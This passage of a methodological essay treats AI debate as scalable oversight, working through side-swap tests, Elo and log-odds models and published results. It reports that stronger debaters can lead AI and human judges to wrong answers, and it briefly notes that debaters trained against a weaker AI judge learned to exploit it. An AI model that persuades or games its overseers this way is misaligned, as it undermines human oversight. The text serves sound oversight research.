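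Arnesen and colleagues also had each pair debate every question from both sides, but they averaged the judge's confidence instead of counting verdicts. Suppose the judge is 90 percent confident in A when A defends the points system and 30 percent confident in A when A defends employer sponsorship. The points system wins both debates, so A and B have one win each. But the judge's average confidence in A is 60 percent, so A wins the question. Averaging confidence detects an advantage in strength that was too small to flip the verdict.

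The experimenter should measure the strength gap on other questions of the same kind, so that the debates she is testing do not also define the gap. She should use the same judge for both, because the size of the gap depends on the judge. Khan and colleagues had three judges read the same transcripts of debates between GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts and GPT-3.5-Turbo with one. The copy with 16 drafts won 77 percent of debates when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 73 percent when Claude 2.1 judged and 64 percent when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, which corresponds to leads of 214, 171 and 102 points. Changing the judge can also change which debater wins more often. Against Claude 2.1 with a single draft, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts won 42 percent of debates when GPT-4-Turbo judged and 53 percent when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

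Human judges may also differ from AI judges. Khan and colleagues found that two debaters that AI judges had placed 139 points apart produced very similar results with human judges, and suggested that humans and language models find different things persuasive. A 150-point flip threshold therefore means little unless we know which judge was used.

The size of a gap also depends on how much the judge relies on the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ratings were closer together on questions without a hidden text, possibly because the judge could use its own knowledge. Similarly, when Elasky and colleagues showed the same programming debates to a stronger judge, the advantage of a full debate over a single advocate shrank by about three quarters, because the new judge was better at assessing the programs by itself. A judge who already knows a lot about immigration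 may be equally hard to sway, so a gap of 200 points measured on unfamiliar stories could be much smaller in debates about immigration.

### General ability is a poor substitute

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to run the tournament, even though taking each model's rating from a public leaderboard would be easier. The paper compared 13 models' performance in debate with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer the top model's answers to the bottom model's about 83 percent of the time.

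Greater general ability gave the models almost no benefit as debaters. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed nearly flat. Two of the other three datasets showed a similar pattern, and on the third both ratings were mostly flat. These results do not support treating the 274-point Arena gap as a gap in debating strength.

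However, Engels and colleagues treated the two debaters as one player and the judge as the other, and fitted the ratings to contests between them, rather than matching strong debaters against weak ones. If both debaters become more capable, each argues better but also rebuts better, so the judge may be no easier to mislead. The researchers call the flat line "an expected result of the adversarial nature of debate." So the experiment doesn't show that more capable models fail to out-argue weaker ones.

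Head-to-head results suggest that attempts to vary debater strength often succeed. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than the number of drafts or critiques did, but extra drafts and critiques could reverse the order of neighbouring models. GPT-4-Turbo won 58 percent of debates against Claude 2.1 when both had a single draft, but Claude 2.1 won 55 percent when it had four drafts and eight critiques and GPT-4-Turbo had no extra drafts or critiques. An experimenter can reasonably guess from general ability which debater is stronger, but has to run debates to find out by how much.

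### Strong on one side, weak on the other

Khan and colleagues assume that the debaters they compare "perform equally well across all questions." A model reluctant to defend one position breaks this assumption. Some researchers therefore give each debater separate ratings, based on whether it has the correct answer or, as Carro and colleagues did, on whether it agrees with the position it defends.

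Suppose A argues very well for the points system and poorly for employer sponsorship, while B is equally good at both. Their debates might turn out like this:

| Argues for X | Argues for Y | X wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90% |
| A | B | 75% |
| B | A | 75% |
| B | B | 50% |

A wins 75 percent of its debates against B when it defends X and 25 percent when it defends Y. Averaged over both sides, its win rate is 50 percent, so A and B have the same Elo rating. An experimenter who ran only the side swap would see that the debaters are equally strong and that X, the points system, wins 75 percent of the time with either of them. She might conclude that X has the better case.

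The self-play debates expose the problem, because X's lead disappears when B argues both sides, but they do not show which model represents the question fairly. A may be neglecting the case for employer sponsorship, or B may be missing the best arguments for the points system. Running the same debates with a third and a fourth model would show which of the two is unusual, unless they all miss the same arguments.

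## Separating the effect of the position from the effect of the debater

After a side swap on the immigration question, the experimenter has two win rates for the points system, one with each model as its advocate. To work out how much of the judge's preference comes from the policies and how much from the debaters, she has to assume how the two effects combine. The usual assumption is that they add in log-odds.

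The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A position that wins 75 percent of its debates has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. Log-odds of zero mean an even contest, and log-odds of −1.1 mean that the position wins about 25 percent of the time. The effects of the position and the debater can't sensibly be added as percentages, because a better advocate might raise a position from 50 to 80 percent but couldn't add 30 points to one that already wins 90 percent.

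### The additive model

The model has three terms:

log-odds that the judge picks X = p + (s_X − s_Y) + o.

Here p is the position effect, s_X and s_Y are the strengths of the two advocates, and o is the order effect, positive when X has the better place in the order and negative when Y has it. If p is above zero, X wins most debates between equal advocates once order is balanced. The term p covers everything that stays with the position, including the judge's prior as well as the merits of the case.

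When p and o are zero, this is the Elo formula in different units. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.3, so one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points.

Suppose the position effect for the points system is 0.8 in log-odds, debater A is stronger than debater B by 1.5, and the experimenter has balanced the order. When A argues for the points system, its log-odds of winning are 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3, so it wins 91 percent of the time. When B argues for it, they are 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, so it wins 33 percent of the time and the opposing policy usually wins.

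In practice the experimenter sees only the win rates and has to work backwards. Adding the two log-odds cancels the debaters, and subtracting them cancels the position:

- position effect = (2.3 + (−0.7)) / 2 = 0.8
- strength gap = (2.3 − (−0.7)) / 2 = 1.5

The points system starts to lose when its advocate is weaker by more than 0.8, or about 139 Elo points (0.8 × 174). The gap between A and B is about 261 points, well above that threshold.

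If the position effect is 2.0 and the debaters are unchanged, the points system wins 97 percent of the time when A defends it and 62 percent when B does. It stays the favourite even with B because the threshold has risen to about 347 points.

The order effect cancels out if the experimenter runs all four combinations of debater assignment and speaking order. Suppose opening raises a side's log-odds of winning by 0.4 and speaking second lowers them by 0.4. When A argues for the points system, its log-odds are 2.7 if A opens and 1.9 if B opens. When B argues for it, they are −0.3 if B opens and −1.1 if A opens. The average of the four is 0.8, as before. If the points system opened every debate, the experimenter would average 2.7 and −0.3 and get 1.2, overstating the position effect by 0.4. If A opened every debate, the estimate of the position effect would be correct, but the strength gap would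 be estimated at 1.9 instead of 1.5.

### Two cautions about the arithmetic

Averaging the win rates before taking logarithms understates the gap between the debaters on lopsided questions. In the first example, A wins 91 percent of its debates for the points system and 67 percent of those for employer sponsorship, an average of 79 percent. The Elo formula converts this to a lead of 229 points instead of 261. In the second example, A wins 97 and 38 percent, and the same calculation gives only 126 points, although A's advantage has not changed. The side-averaged win rate that Khan and colleagues use has this bias. It still identifies the stronger debater, but an experimenter who compares the resulting rating gap with a flip threshold will think the verdict safer than it is. Fitting the full model, with a separate position effect for each question, avoids the problem.

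The estimates are also imprecise. With 20 debates in each arrangement, the position effect of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.46, which gives a 95 percent interval for the flip threshold of roughly −16 to 294 Elo points. Because this interval includes zero, forty debates on a single question would not establish that the points system is the better-placed policy. With 100 debates in each arrangement, the interval narrows to about 70 to 208. If a position wins every debate in one arrangement, its log-odds are infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a win and half a loss to the count.

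### The noise baseline

Single verdicts are far less informative than these win rates. Two verdicts can disagree 42 percent of the time even when the debaters make no difference, as in the comparison of identical copies. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline of unswapped reruns, which are new debates with the same models on the same sides.

Call the two win rates for X w₁ and w₂, one for each assignment. A verdict from the first assignment and a verdict from the second disagree with probability

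w₁(1 − w₂) + w₂(1 − w₁).

Two verdicts from the same assignment disagree with probability 2w₁(1 − w₁) or 2w₂(1 − w₂), depending on the assignment. Subtracting the average of these two from the probability that verdicts disagree across the swap leaves (w₁ − w₂)². This is zero when the debaters make no difference, however noisy the judge is. But squaring makes a moderate debater effect look very small. If the swap moves X's chance of winning from 55 percent to 45 percent, the favourite changes, but verdicts disagree across the swap only one percentage point more often than in ordinary reruns.

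Some of this noise comes from the judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four AI judges compare the same pairs of chatbot answers ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero, settings that many developers expect to make verdicts repeatable. On one set of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts disagreed in 0.13 percent of rerun pairs, compared with 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An experimenter could use this evidence to choose a steadier judge, at least for chatbot answers.

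In a pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 prompts ten times each and gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, about a third of the pairs of runs disagreed. Ayyagari recommends reporting both the share of items on which a judge's verdicts differ and how often they differ on those items. The first figure rises with the number of reruns, because each one is another chance for a different verdict, so it is comparable only between judges rerun the same number of times.

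These figures are too low to serve as a baseline for a side swap because they were measured on fixed texts. A side swap requires new speeches, which vary from run to run even if the judge is consistent. An experimenter who measured noise by having the judge reread one transcript would mistake this variation for an effect of the debaters. The baseline rerun therefore has to repeat everything the swap repeats, including writing the speeches.

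*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) estimated how many repeats a dependable verdict takes. Two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, at the default temperature. On average, a majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95 percent of the time, and on the least stable questions it took 15. But the number of repeats needed depends heavily on how close the contest is. If X wins 70 percent of debates, the majority of 15 will favour X about 95 percent of the time, but if X wins only 60 percent, it takes about 65 debates to reach the same reliability.

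### Four statistics

The results of a swap test can be summarised in several ways:

- The **flip rate** is the share of matched pairs, one verdict from before the swap and one from after, in which the winning position differs.
- The **excess flip rate** is the flip rate minus the rate of disagreement in unswapped reruns.
- The **margin shift** is X's win rate with the stronger advocate minus its win rate with the weaker one. Where the judge reports a confidence or a score, the experimenter can use the average of that instead.
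- The **flip threshold**, introduced earlier, is the position effect expressed as a strength gap.

The two worked examples give these values, rounded to whole numbers:

| Statistic | Position effect 0.8 | Position effect 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 64% | 38% |
| Disagreement in unswapped reruns | 30% | 26% |
| Excess flip rate | 33 points | 12 points |
| Margin shift | 58 points | 35 points |
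| Flip threshold | 139 Elo points | 347 Elo points |

The flip rate is the easiest measure to misread. In the right-hand column, single verdicts change 38 percent of the time, mostly by chance, even though the points system is more likely to win whichever debater argues for it.

Published flip rates also follow different definitions. Ayyagari counts the share of rerun pairs that disagree, whereas Yagubyan counts the share of trials that go against the majority. If a judge picks X 70 percent of the time, Ayyagari's method gives 42 percent and Yagubyan's gives 30 percent. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's decision on text containing errors with its decision on the clean version. This measure is close to a swap test's flip rate, and the paper describes it as measuring the stability of decisions, not their correctness.

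Subtracting the baseline removes the flips expected by chance, but the excess flip rate doesn't reliably show whether the favourite changed. If X's win rate falls from 99 percent to 69 percent, the excess is 9 points and X is still the favourite. If it falls from 55 percent to 45 percent, the excess is only 1 point, but Y becomes the favourite.

The margin shift doesn't have this fault, and chance makes it less precise but doesn't inflate it on average. However, it shrinks near the ends of the scale. In the table, the same pair of debaters produces a shift of 58 points on one question and 35 on the other, so a small shift may mean that the debaters are well matched or that the question is one-sided. The shift in log-odds is 3.0 on both questions, twice the strength gap. A margin shift based on scores also needs a judge who uses the whole scale, because scores that are always 8 for the winner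 and 7 for the loser add no information to the verdict.

The flip threshold is the most useful number for a government deciding whether to trust a recommendation, because the government can compare it with the gaps in strength between the AI models it might use. It is also the number that depends most on the additive formula being correct. An experimenter who has tested only a 50-point gap and reports a threshold of 347 points is assuming the formula holds far outside her data.

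### Ranking debaters and testing verdicts

Most studies that swapped sides in AI debates were designed to rank the debaters. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) proposed debate as a benchmark for language models. It tested nine models on 25 topics, such as whether school uniforms should be compulsory and whether the penny should stay in circulation. Each pair of models debated each topic twice, swapping sides, and GPT-4 scored both debaters and named a winner. A model won the topic if it won both debates, or won one and tied the other. If each model won once, the topic was a draw.

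Moniri and colleagues wanted to measure the debater's strength, s, so they swapped the sides to cancel the effects of position, p, and speaking order, o. This worked well for their purpose, since the resulting ranking disagreed with Chatbot Arena's on only 3 of the 36 pairs of models. Swapping cancels a judge's preference for a side or a speaking place, but a judge who likes one model's style will reward it on both sides. Their conclusion that "the judge cannot bias the game" because the game is symmetrical is therefore too strong. They partly concede this, noting that a weak judge may reward whichever model is better at convincing it.

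A swap test uses the same debates as the ranking but records which side won each one. When each model wins once, the ranking records a draw, but the same side has won both times, so the test counts the verdict as stable. When one model wins both debates, the ranking records a victory for that model, and the test records a flip because the winning side changed.

Read in this way, their published results contain a sizeable swap test. When two different models debated, the verdict followed the model on about 433 of 900 combinations of topic and pairing, or 48 percent. They also had each model debate itself twice on every topic, which supplies a baseline of unswapped reruns with fresh speeches. In those debates the winning side changed on about 22 of 225 topics, or 10 percent. The excess flip rate is therefore about 38 percentage points, but the pairings differ enormously:

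| Pairing | Flip rate | Average of the two self-play baselines | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b | 96% | 10% | 86 points |
| Llama-2-70b and Llama-2-7b | 36% | 6% | 30 points |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b | 12% | 14% | −2 points |

The additive model predicts this. GPT-4 was so much stronger than Llama-2-7b that the gap exceeded the position effect on 24 of the 25 topics. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70b were close in strength, and swapping them changed the winner no more often than rerunning a debate between copies of the same model. With 25 topics per pairing, only the large differences in the table are informative. Self-play is also an imperfect baseline for a mismatched pair, since reruns of a lopsided debate may vary more or less than reruns of an even one.

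The side listed first on a topic also always opened, so the effect of the position is mixed with the effect of speaking order. Published topic-by-topic verdicts cover eight of the nine models debating themselves, with 16 debates per topic. The opening side won all 16 debates on whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and the closing side won all 16 on the penny. A judge influenced only by order would have favored the opening side on both topics or the closing side on both, so some of the preference must come from the positions. Measuring how much would require debates in which the other side opens.

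Later tournaments have the same aim. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) turned existing test questions into debates and rated eleven models with two systems, including the Bradley–Terry model that underlies the Elo formula. Reedi and colleagues played each match in four configurations, so that each debater argued both the correct and the incorrect side, speaking first and second on each. This fully crossed design would let someone estimate the effects of position, debater and speaking order separately, but they used it to rank their prompts.

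The same set of debates can therefore be useful for ranking models and fail a swap test, or the reverse. A topic on which the same side always wins is useless for a leaderboard because it doesn't distinguish between models. Someone who wants advice on immigration would worry more about a topic on which the stronger model always wins, because the verdict then depends on the debater rather than the position.

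### What to do with ties

A "tie" can mean that a judge declared a single debate even, or that each debater won once in a pair of debates. Carro and colleagues counted the second kind, a one-all split, as half a win when they fitted ratings, but dropped ties from their significance tests. Their simultaneous debates covered six pairings of models on 145 questions each, and 185 decisive trials remained after the ties were dropped. Dropping ties is reasonable when testing which model is stronger, but it would be a serious error when testing whether the verdict follows the position, because a one-all split usually means that the same position won with either advocate.

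Tied verdicts on single debates raise a different question, which is whether a move from X to a tie is a flip. Ayyagari counts a tie as half a win in the win rates but counts any change of verdict as a flip, so a move from a win to a tie weighs as much as a complete reversal. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* separates changes from neutral to one side, from one side to neutral, and from one side to the other. Debate experiments would do well to make the same distinction. If the judge recommends the points system before the swap and calls the debate a tie afterwards, the debaters have affected the verdict, but the judge has not reversed its recommendation.

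Forbidding ties doesn't remove the problem, because a judge who sees no difference between two positions must then pick one, and may do so almost at random. In Yagubyan's experiment, the two judges kept naming winners even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Asking judges to state their confidence with each verdict at least shows which flips happened on questions they considered close.

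### From one question to many

Debates on the same question share its position effect, so 2,000 debates on 100 questions are not 2,000 independent pieces of evidence. If verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 debates on each of 100 questions give an estimate of the overall win rate about as precise as 190 independent debates would. This matters less for the comparison across the swap, because both arrangements use the same questions and the position effects cancel. But one debater may have a large advantage on some questions and none on others, so the experimenter still needs many questions to generalise.

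A bootstrap can take this into account. The experimenter draws questions at random from her set, with replacement, keeps both sides of the swap together for each question, and recalculates the statistic. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on which questions she chose. Ayyagari used a version that drew prompts and then a single judge run for each. Between 4 and 6 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models on Gemini 2.5 Pro's leaderboards were too small to distinguish from chance, and most of that uncertainty came from the limited set of prompts, not from the judge. Once each question has enough repeats, money for more debates is usually better spent on new questions.

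The alternative is a multilevel model, which estimates the position effect for each question and how much those effects vary. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) fitted such a model to discussions among copies of the same model, with separate terms for questions and for models, to predict whether a panel that began with a correct majority would collapse. Questions differed far more than models did. But the study included only four models, and the 95 percent interval for the spread between models ran from 0 to 2.07 in log-odds, so that spread could have been negligible or very large. A swap test with two debaters is limited in the same way, because it provides almost no evidence about how other debaters would do, even if it reveals a good deal about how questions vary.

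The number of verdicts a strength gap could change depends on the spread of position effects. Suppose position effects are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A gap of 0.5, or 87 Elo points, exceeds the position effect on 38 percent of questions, while a gap of 1.5, or 261 points, exceeds it on 87 percent. The gap between the same two debaters could change far fewer verdicts on questions with clear answers than on close moral dilemmas.

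Averages over questions can hide these effects. For example, A might be stronger than B by 1.5 on 50 economic questions and weaker by 1.5 on 50 moral ones, with a position effect of 0.8 on every question. The two debaters then win equally often overall, so they have the same rating and the average margin shift from A to B is zero. Yet swapping the debaters changes the favoured position on all 100 questions. Averaging X's win rate over questions is no better, because X is an arbitrary label for the first-listed answer, and the points system has nothing in common with the first-listed answer to a question about euthanasia.

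Averages can also hide changes on individual questions when the judges are real. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Ayyagari found that individual verdicts changed from run to run, but no model's overall win or loss against the reference model changed in ten runs, because the individual changes cancelled out. Yagubyan's judges departed from their own most common verdict on about 14 percent of trials on average. The medians were 4 and 6 percent, but the worst question reached 56 percent, which is possible because ties were a third outcome. A stable or low average therefore doesn't guarantee a stable verdict on the question a government wants answered. The experimenter should report the margin shift for each question, or at least the number of questions on which the favourite changed.

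### When the effects do not simply add

The additive model assumes that a debater's advantage is the same on both sides of a question. That assumption fails in the example at the end of the previous section, where A argued well for only one side. The log-odds of X winning were 2.2 when A argued both sides, 0 when B did, and 1.1 in both mixed debates. The side swap alone gives a strength gap of zero and a position effect of 1.1. That position effect doesn't match either model's debates against itself, because it is the average of A's 2.2 and B's 0.

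The self-play debates test whether the effects add. If they do, A against A and B against B should both give the position effect calculated from the swap. In the first worked example, X should win about 69 percent of the debates in each pairing. If X wins 85 percent in one pairing and 50 percent in the other, the experimenter should report how well each model argues for each position instead of giving each model a single strength.

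In the sequential debates of Carro and colleagues, GPT-4o's rating depended heavily on whether it agreed with its assigned position, while the ratings of o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash depended on this much less. A side swap between GPT-4o and o3 would therefore measure a different strength gap depending on which of the two positions GPT-4o believes.

The position effect can also change with the debaters' overall skill. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the correct answer had a larger advantage when the debaters were more persuasive. A threshold measured with weak debaters would then be too low for strong ones. On a question with no answer key, stronger debaters might instead shrink or reverse the leading position's advantage, which is another reason to run the strong/strong and weak/weak debates described earlier.

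## Results on questions with known answers

When a question has an answer key, the experimenter knows which position should win and can check whether it still wins when the weaker debater argues for it.

Cross-play lets an evaluator observe a weak debater defending the correct answer against a strong debater defending a wrong one. In self-play the two sides are equally strong, so the correct answer's win rate measures only its advantage between equal debaters. The evaluator can estimate how large a difference in strength would cancel that advantage, but the estimate relies on the additive model. Most published figures for the accuracy of debate come from self-play.

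### Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers

Khan and colleagues' December 2023 tournament of 20 debaters is the usual starting point, though its models are now long out of date. Each of the 40 pairings debated 291 questions from both sides, producing 80 win rates.

A debater's overall Elo rating ignores which answer is correct. To find out whether the truth helped, Khan and colleagues used the answer key to treat each debater as two players, one that always defends the correct answer and one that always defends the incorrect answer. Debater 1 then has a correct rating, E₁ᶜ, and an incorrect rating, E₁ᴵ. When debater 1 defends the correct answer against debater 2, the predicted chance that the correct answer wins is

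P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400)).

A debater's correct-answer advantage is its correct rating minus its incorrect rating. Suppose A has a correct rating of 150 and an incorrect rating of 0, while B, the weaker debater, has ratings of 40 and −60. If B defends the correct answer against A, it has a 40-point lead and wins about 56 percent of the time. If A's incorrect rating were 100 instead, B would win only about 41 percent of the time. The wrong answer would then usually win, even though both debaters would still be more persuasive when defending the correct answer.

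In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Both results held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same debates. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. They concluded that telling the truth is easier than lying on these questions.

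A weak debater can still lose when it argues for the correct answer. Suppose better training raises a debater's correct rating by 200 points and its incorrect rating by 120. Its correct-answer advantage grows by 80 points, but an opponent that has not improved is now more likely to lose to it even when the opponent is defending the correct answer.

Consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody argues for the other, shows the danger of an unequal contest. Khan and colleagues found that making the consultant more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy, whereas making both debaters more persuasive raised it.

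### A weak advocate with the right answer

The tournament's published tables average each pairing's win rate over both assignments, so they do not directly show how often the weaker debater won with the correct answer, but they do set an upper limit. If the weaker debater wins a share w_C of its debates with the correct answer and a share w_I of those with the incorrect one, its average is (w_C + w_I)/2. Since w_I cannot be less than zero, w_C can be at most twice the average.

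GPT-3.5-Turbo, writing a single draft, won 13.5 percent of its debates against a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its speeches after choosing among 16 critiques. It therefore won at most 27 percent of the debates in which it defended the correct answer, which means the wrong answer won at least 73 percent of the time when Claude defended it. The true figure is probably higher, since GPT-3.5-Turbo must have won a few debates with the wrong answer too.

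The same calculation shows that the correct answer usually lost in four of the 40 pairings when the weaker debater defended it:

| Defends the correct answer | Defends the wrong answer | Weaker debater's average win rate | Correct answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | 13.5% | at most 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 drafts | GPT-4-Turbo, 4 drafts and 8 critiques | 17.1% | at most 34% |
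| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 drafts | GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | 18.1% | at most 36% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | 22.6% | at most 45% |

The last row comes closest to a pure strength swap, because the same model argued both sides. Extra drafts were enough to make the wrong answer more likely to win than the right one. Sampling error makes the limit uncertain by several points, but the actual win rate is probably well below it.

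In the other 36 pairings, the averages are not enough to determine which answer won more often. The additive model suggests that the correct answer still wins most debates when its defender is slightly weaker. Between two versions of GPT-4-Turbo, the most lopsided result was 59 percent to 41. If the correct answer had the same advantage in that pairing as in self-play between copies of GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts, where it won 76 percent of debates, it would still win about 66 percent when the weaker version defended it.

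A more accurate judge did not prevent the correct answer from losing when a weak debater argued for it. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges when the debaters were evenly matched, but with it judging, the correct answer could win at most 27 percent of debates in the first row of the table. On the same transcripts, the limit was 43 percent with Claude 2.1 and 59 percent with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is too high to show that the correct answer lost. This pattern makes sense if a more discerning judge is better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and so is more likely to reject a bad argument even when it supports the right answer.

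### Official answers against better debaters

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* contains a more extreme case, although the researchers' aim was to rank models. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and removed the incorrect options. One model, Pro, defended the official answer. Its opponent, Con, was told that this answer was wrong and had to propose and defend an alternative. The judge, GPT-4o, did not know which answer was official. It could request up to five rounds, and if it still had not chosen a winner, Pro won.

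Each pair of the 11 models debated all 50 questions in both roles, for 5,500 debates in total. The stronger model typically won 70 to 90 percent of a pair's debates. By the same reasoning as before, in any pair where the stronger model won more than 75 percent, the weaker model must have lost most of the debates in which it defended the official answer.

The researchers report that Mistral 7B, the weakest model in the tournament, won only 5 of 50 debates against DeepSeek V3, the strongest, when it argued for the official answer, even though the rules awarded it every undecided debate. That is a win rate of 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 21 percent.

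The judge, GPT-4o, had some knowledge of the subject matter. When it took the test itself, it answered 36 of the same 50 questions (72 percent) correctly. So on at least 31 questions, it ruled against the official answer after a debate even though it had chosen that answer by itself. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

Mistral 7B got only 34 percent of the questions right by itself, so it was often defending an answer it could not have worked out, and a model that is told the answer may still not know how to argue for it. The researchers also trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, which raised its test score from 50 to 82 percent but made it worse at debating them.

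However, exchanging roles in this tournament is not quite a side swap, because Con chooses its own alternative. As Con, DeepSeek V3 may have picked a more plausible wrong answer than Mistral 7B did. In the immigration debate, this would be like letting the stronger debater replace employer sponsorship with whichever policy it found easiest to defend. The result therefore reflects both skill at choosing a position and skill at arguing for it. A cleaner test would fix both answers in advance, as Khan and colleagues did.

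### Questions without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues tested debate on unusually clear-cut questions, which every careful reader of the hidden story had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked quotes that matched the text as verified. When the researchers removed the quotes, judges became less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The correct answer's lead therefore depended partly on evidence the judge could trust.

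*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested whether the pattern extended to other tasks. Some again hid a text from the judge, while others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, gave the judge the same information as the debaters. The researchers had five debaters make opening arguments against each other and sampled 512 pairings. With Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, they calculated separate ratings for each debater when arguing for the correct answer and when arguing for an incorrect one.

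All five debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, often by a wider margin on tasks without a hidden text. But the advantage no longer grew clearly with the debaters' strength. It seemed to grow slightly on tasks with a hidden text and showed no clear trend on the others.

The judge's own knowledge may explain both findings. A judge that can solve a logic problem unaided strongly favors the correct answer from the start, whoever defends it, so better debaters can add little. Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate on these tasks after reading debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Debate modestly improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weaker judge. In the additive model, part of the position effect on these tasks is the judge's prior. The verdict would be stable under a side swap, but the debate would contribute little to that stability.

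A replication on 100 grade-school mathematics problems found much the same thing. Seven models debated in a round robin, in which each debater gave one speech for either the correct solution or a wrong one generated by a model. Across four judges, more persuasive debaters did not lead to more accurate verdicts, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Judges also seemed to prefer debaters from their own model family. GPT-3.5 Turbo sided most often with itself, and Llama 2 7B sided most often with the larger model in its family.

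*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also examined what happens when a model starts out preferring the wrong answer. In these debates, one copy of Gemini Pro 1.5 defended the answer it would have given by itself, and another copy defended the alternative. When the preferred answer was wrong, judges were much better at rejecting it after a debate than after hearing from that model alone. This is encouraging because the copy defending the correct answer was arguing against its own opinion. But the two copies were equally capable, so the result does not show how a weaker opponent would have done.

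### Training both sides

Prompting and extra drafts have limited effect, but models trained to win debates might learn to exploit the judge instead of informing it. Arnesen and colleagues found that training their Llama 3 debater raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, a small but clearly significant gain. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not produced a significant gain. Training consultants, who argue without an opponent, produced no such improvement in the Arnesen study.

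Arnesen and colleagues measured accuracy in self-play, where the trained debater debated a copy of itself, and strength in a round robin between versions of the debater saved during training. The round-robin win rates cannot show whether the correct answer still won after the debaters swapped sides, because they are based on the judge's confidence averaged over both assignments of sides. A debater can win a question on that average even though the same answer won both debates.

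The same experiments also separated the benefit of rebuttal from the benefit of hearing both sides. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither advocate has seen the other's case. This closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so much of what the judge gained from debate came from having a competent case for each answer. The judge loses that benefit when a side swap assigns one answer to a poor advocate.

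Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Human and AI judges in even debates

More recent self-play experiments suggest that the correct answer's lead varies greatly between judges. Carro and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each human judge chose between two specific claims, read one debate, and chose again.

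Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy produced no improvement. When the researchers asked about a related claim instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but this gain was far from statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the correction carried over.

Among AI judges not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

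The Elo formula can turn these accuracies into a rough measure of the correct answer's lead over the wrong one. In the table, the lead after a debate is the flip threshold that the additive model predicts, the strength gap at which the correct answer would begin to lose. A negative lead means the judge favoured the wrong answer.

| Experiment and judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Lead without debate | Lead with debate |
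|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | 48% | 76% | −14 | 200 |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 88% | 70 | 346 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41.3% | 57.6% | −61 | 53 |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 300 | 390 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 305 | 230 |

The two groups of people differ by almost 300 points. Khan's judges were trained and selected and had verified quotes, while many of Carro's began with a false belief and read a single debate. For Carro's judges, a strength gap of 53 points might be enough to make the wrong answer more likely to win. That figure is uncertain because, with about 100 judges per experiment, 57.6 percent has a margin of error of around 10 percentage points, so the correct answer may have had no lead.

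GPT-5.2 looks like the hardest judge to mislead, but it had 300 of its 390 points before it read anything. A side swap with this judge would probably produce very few flips. That result would not show that debate brings out the truth, because the judge could already answer most of the questions correctly.

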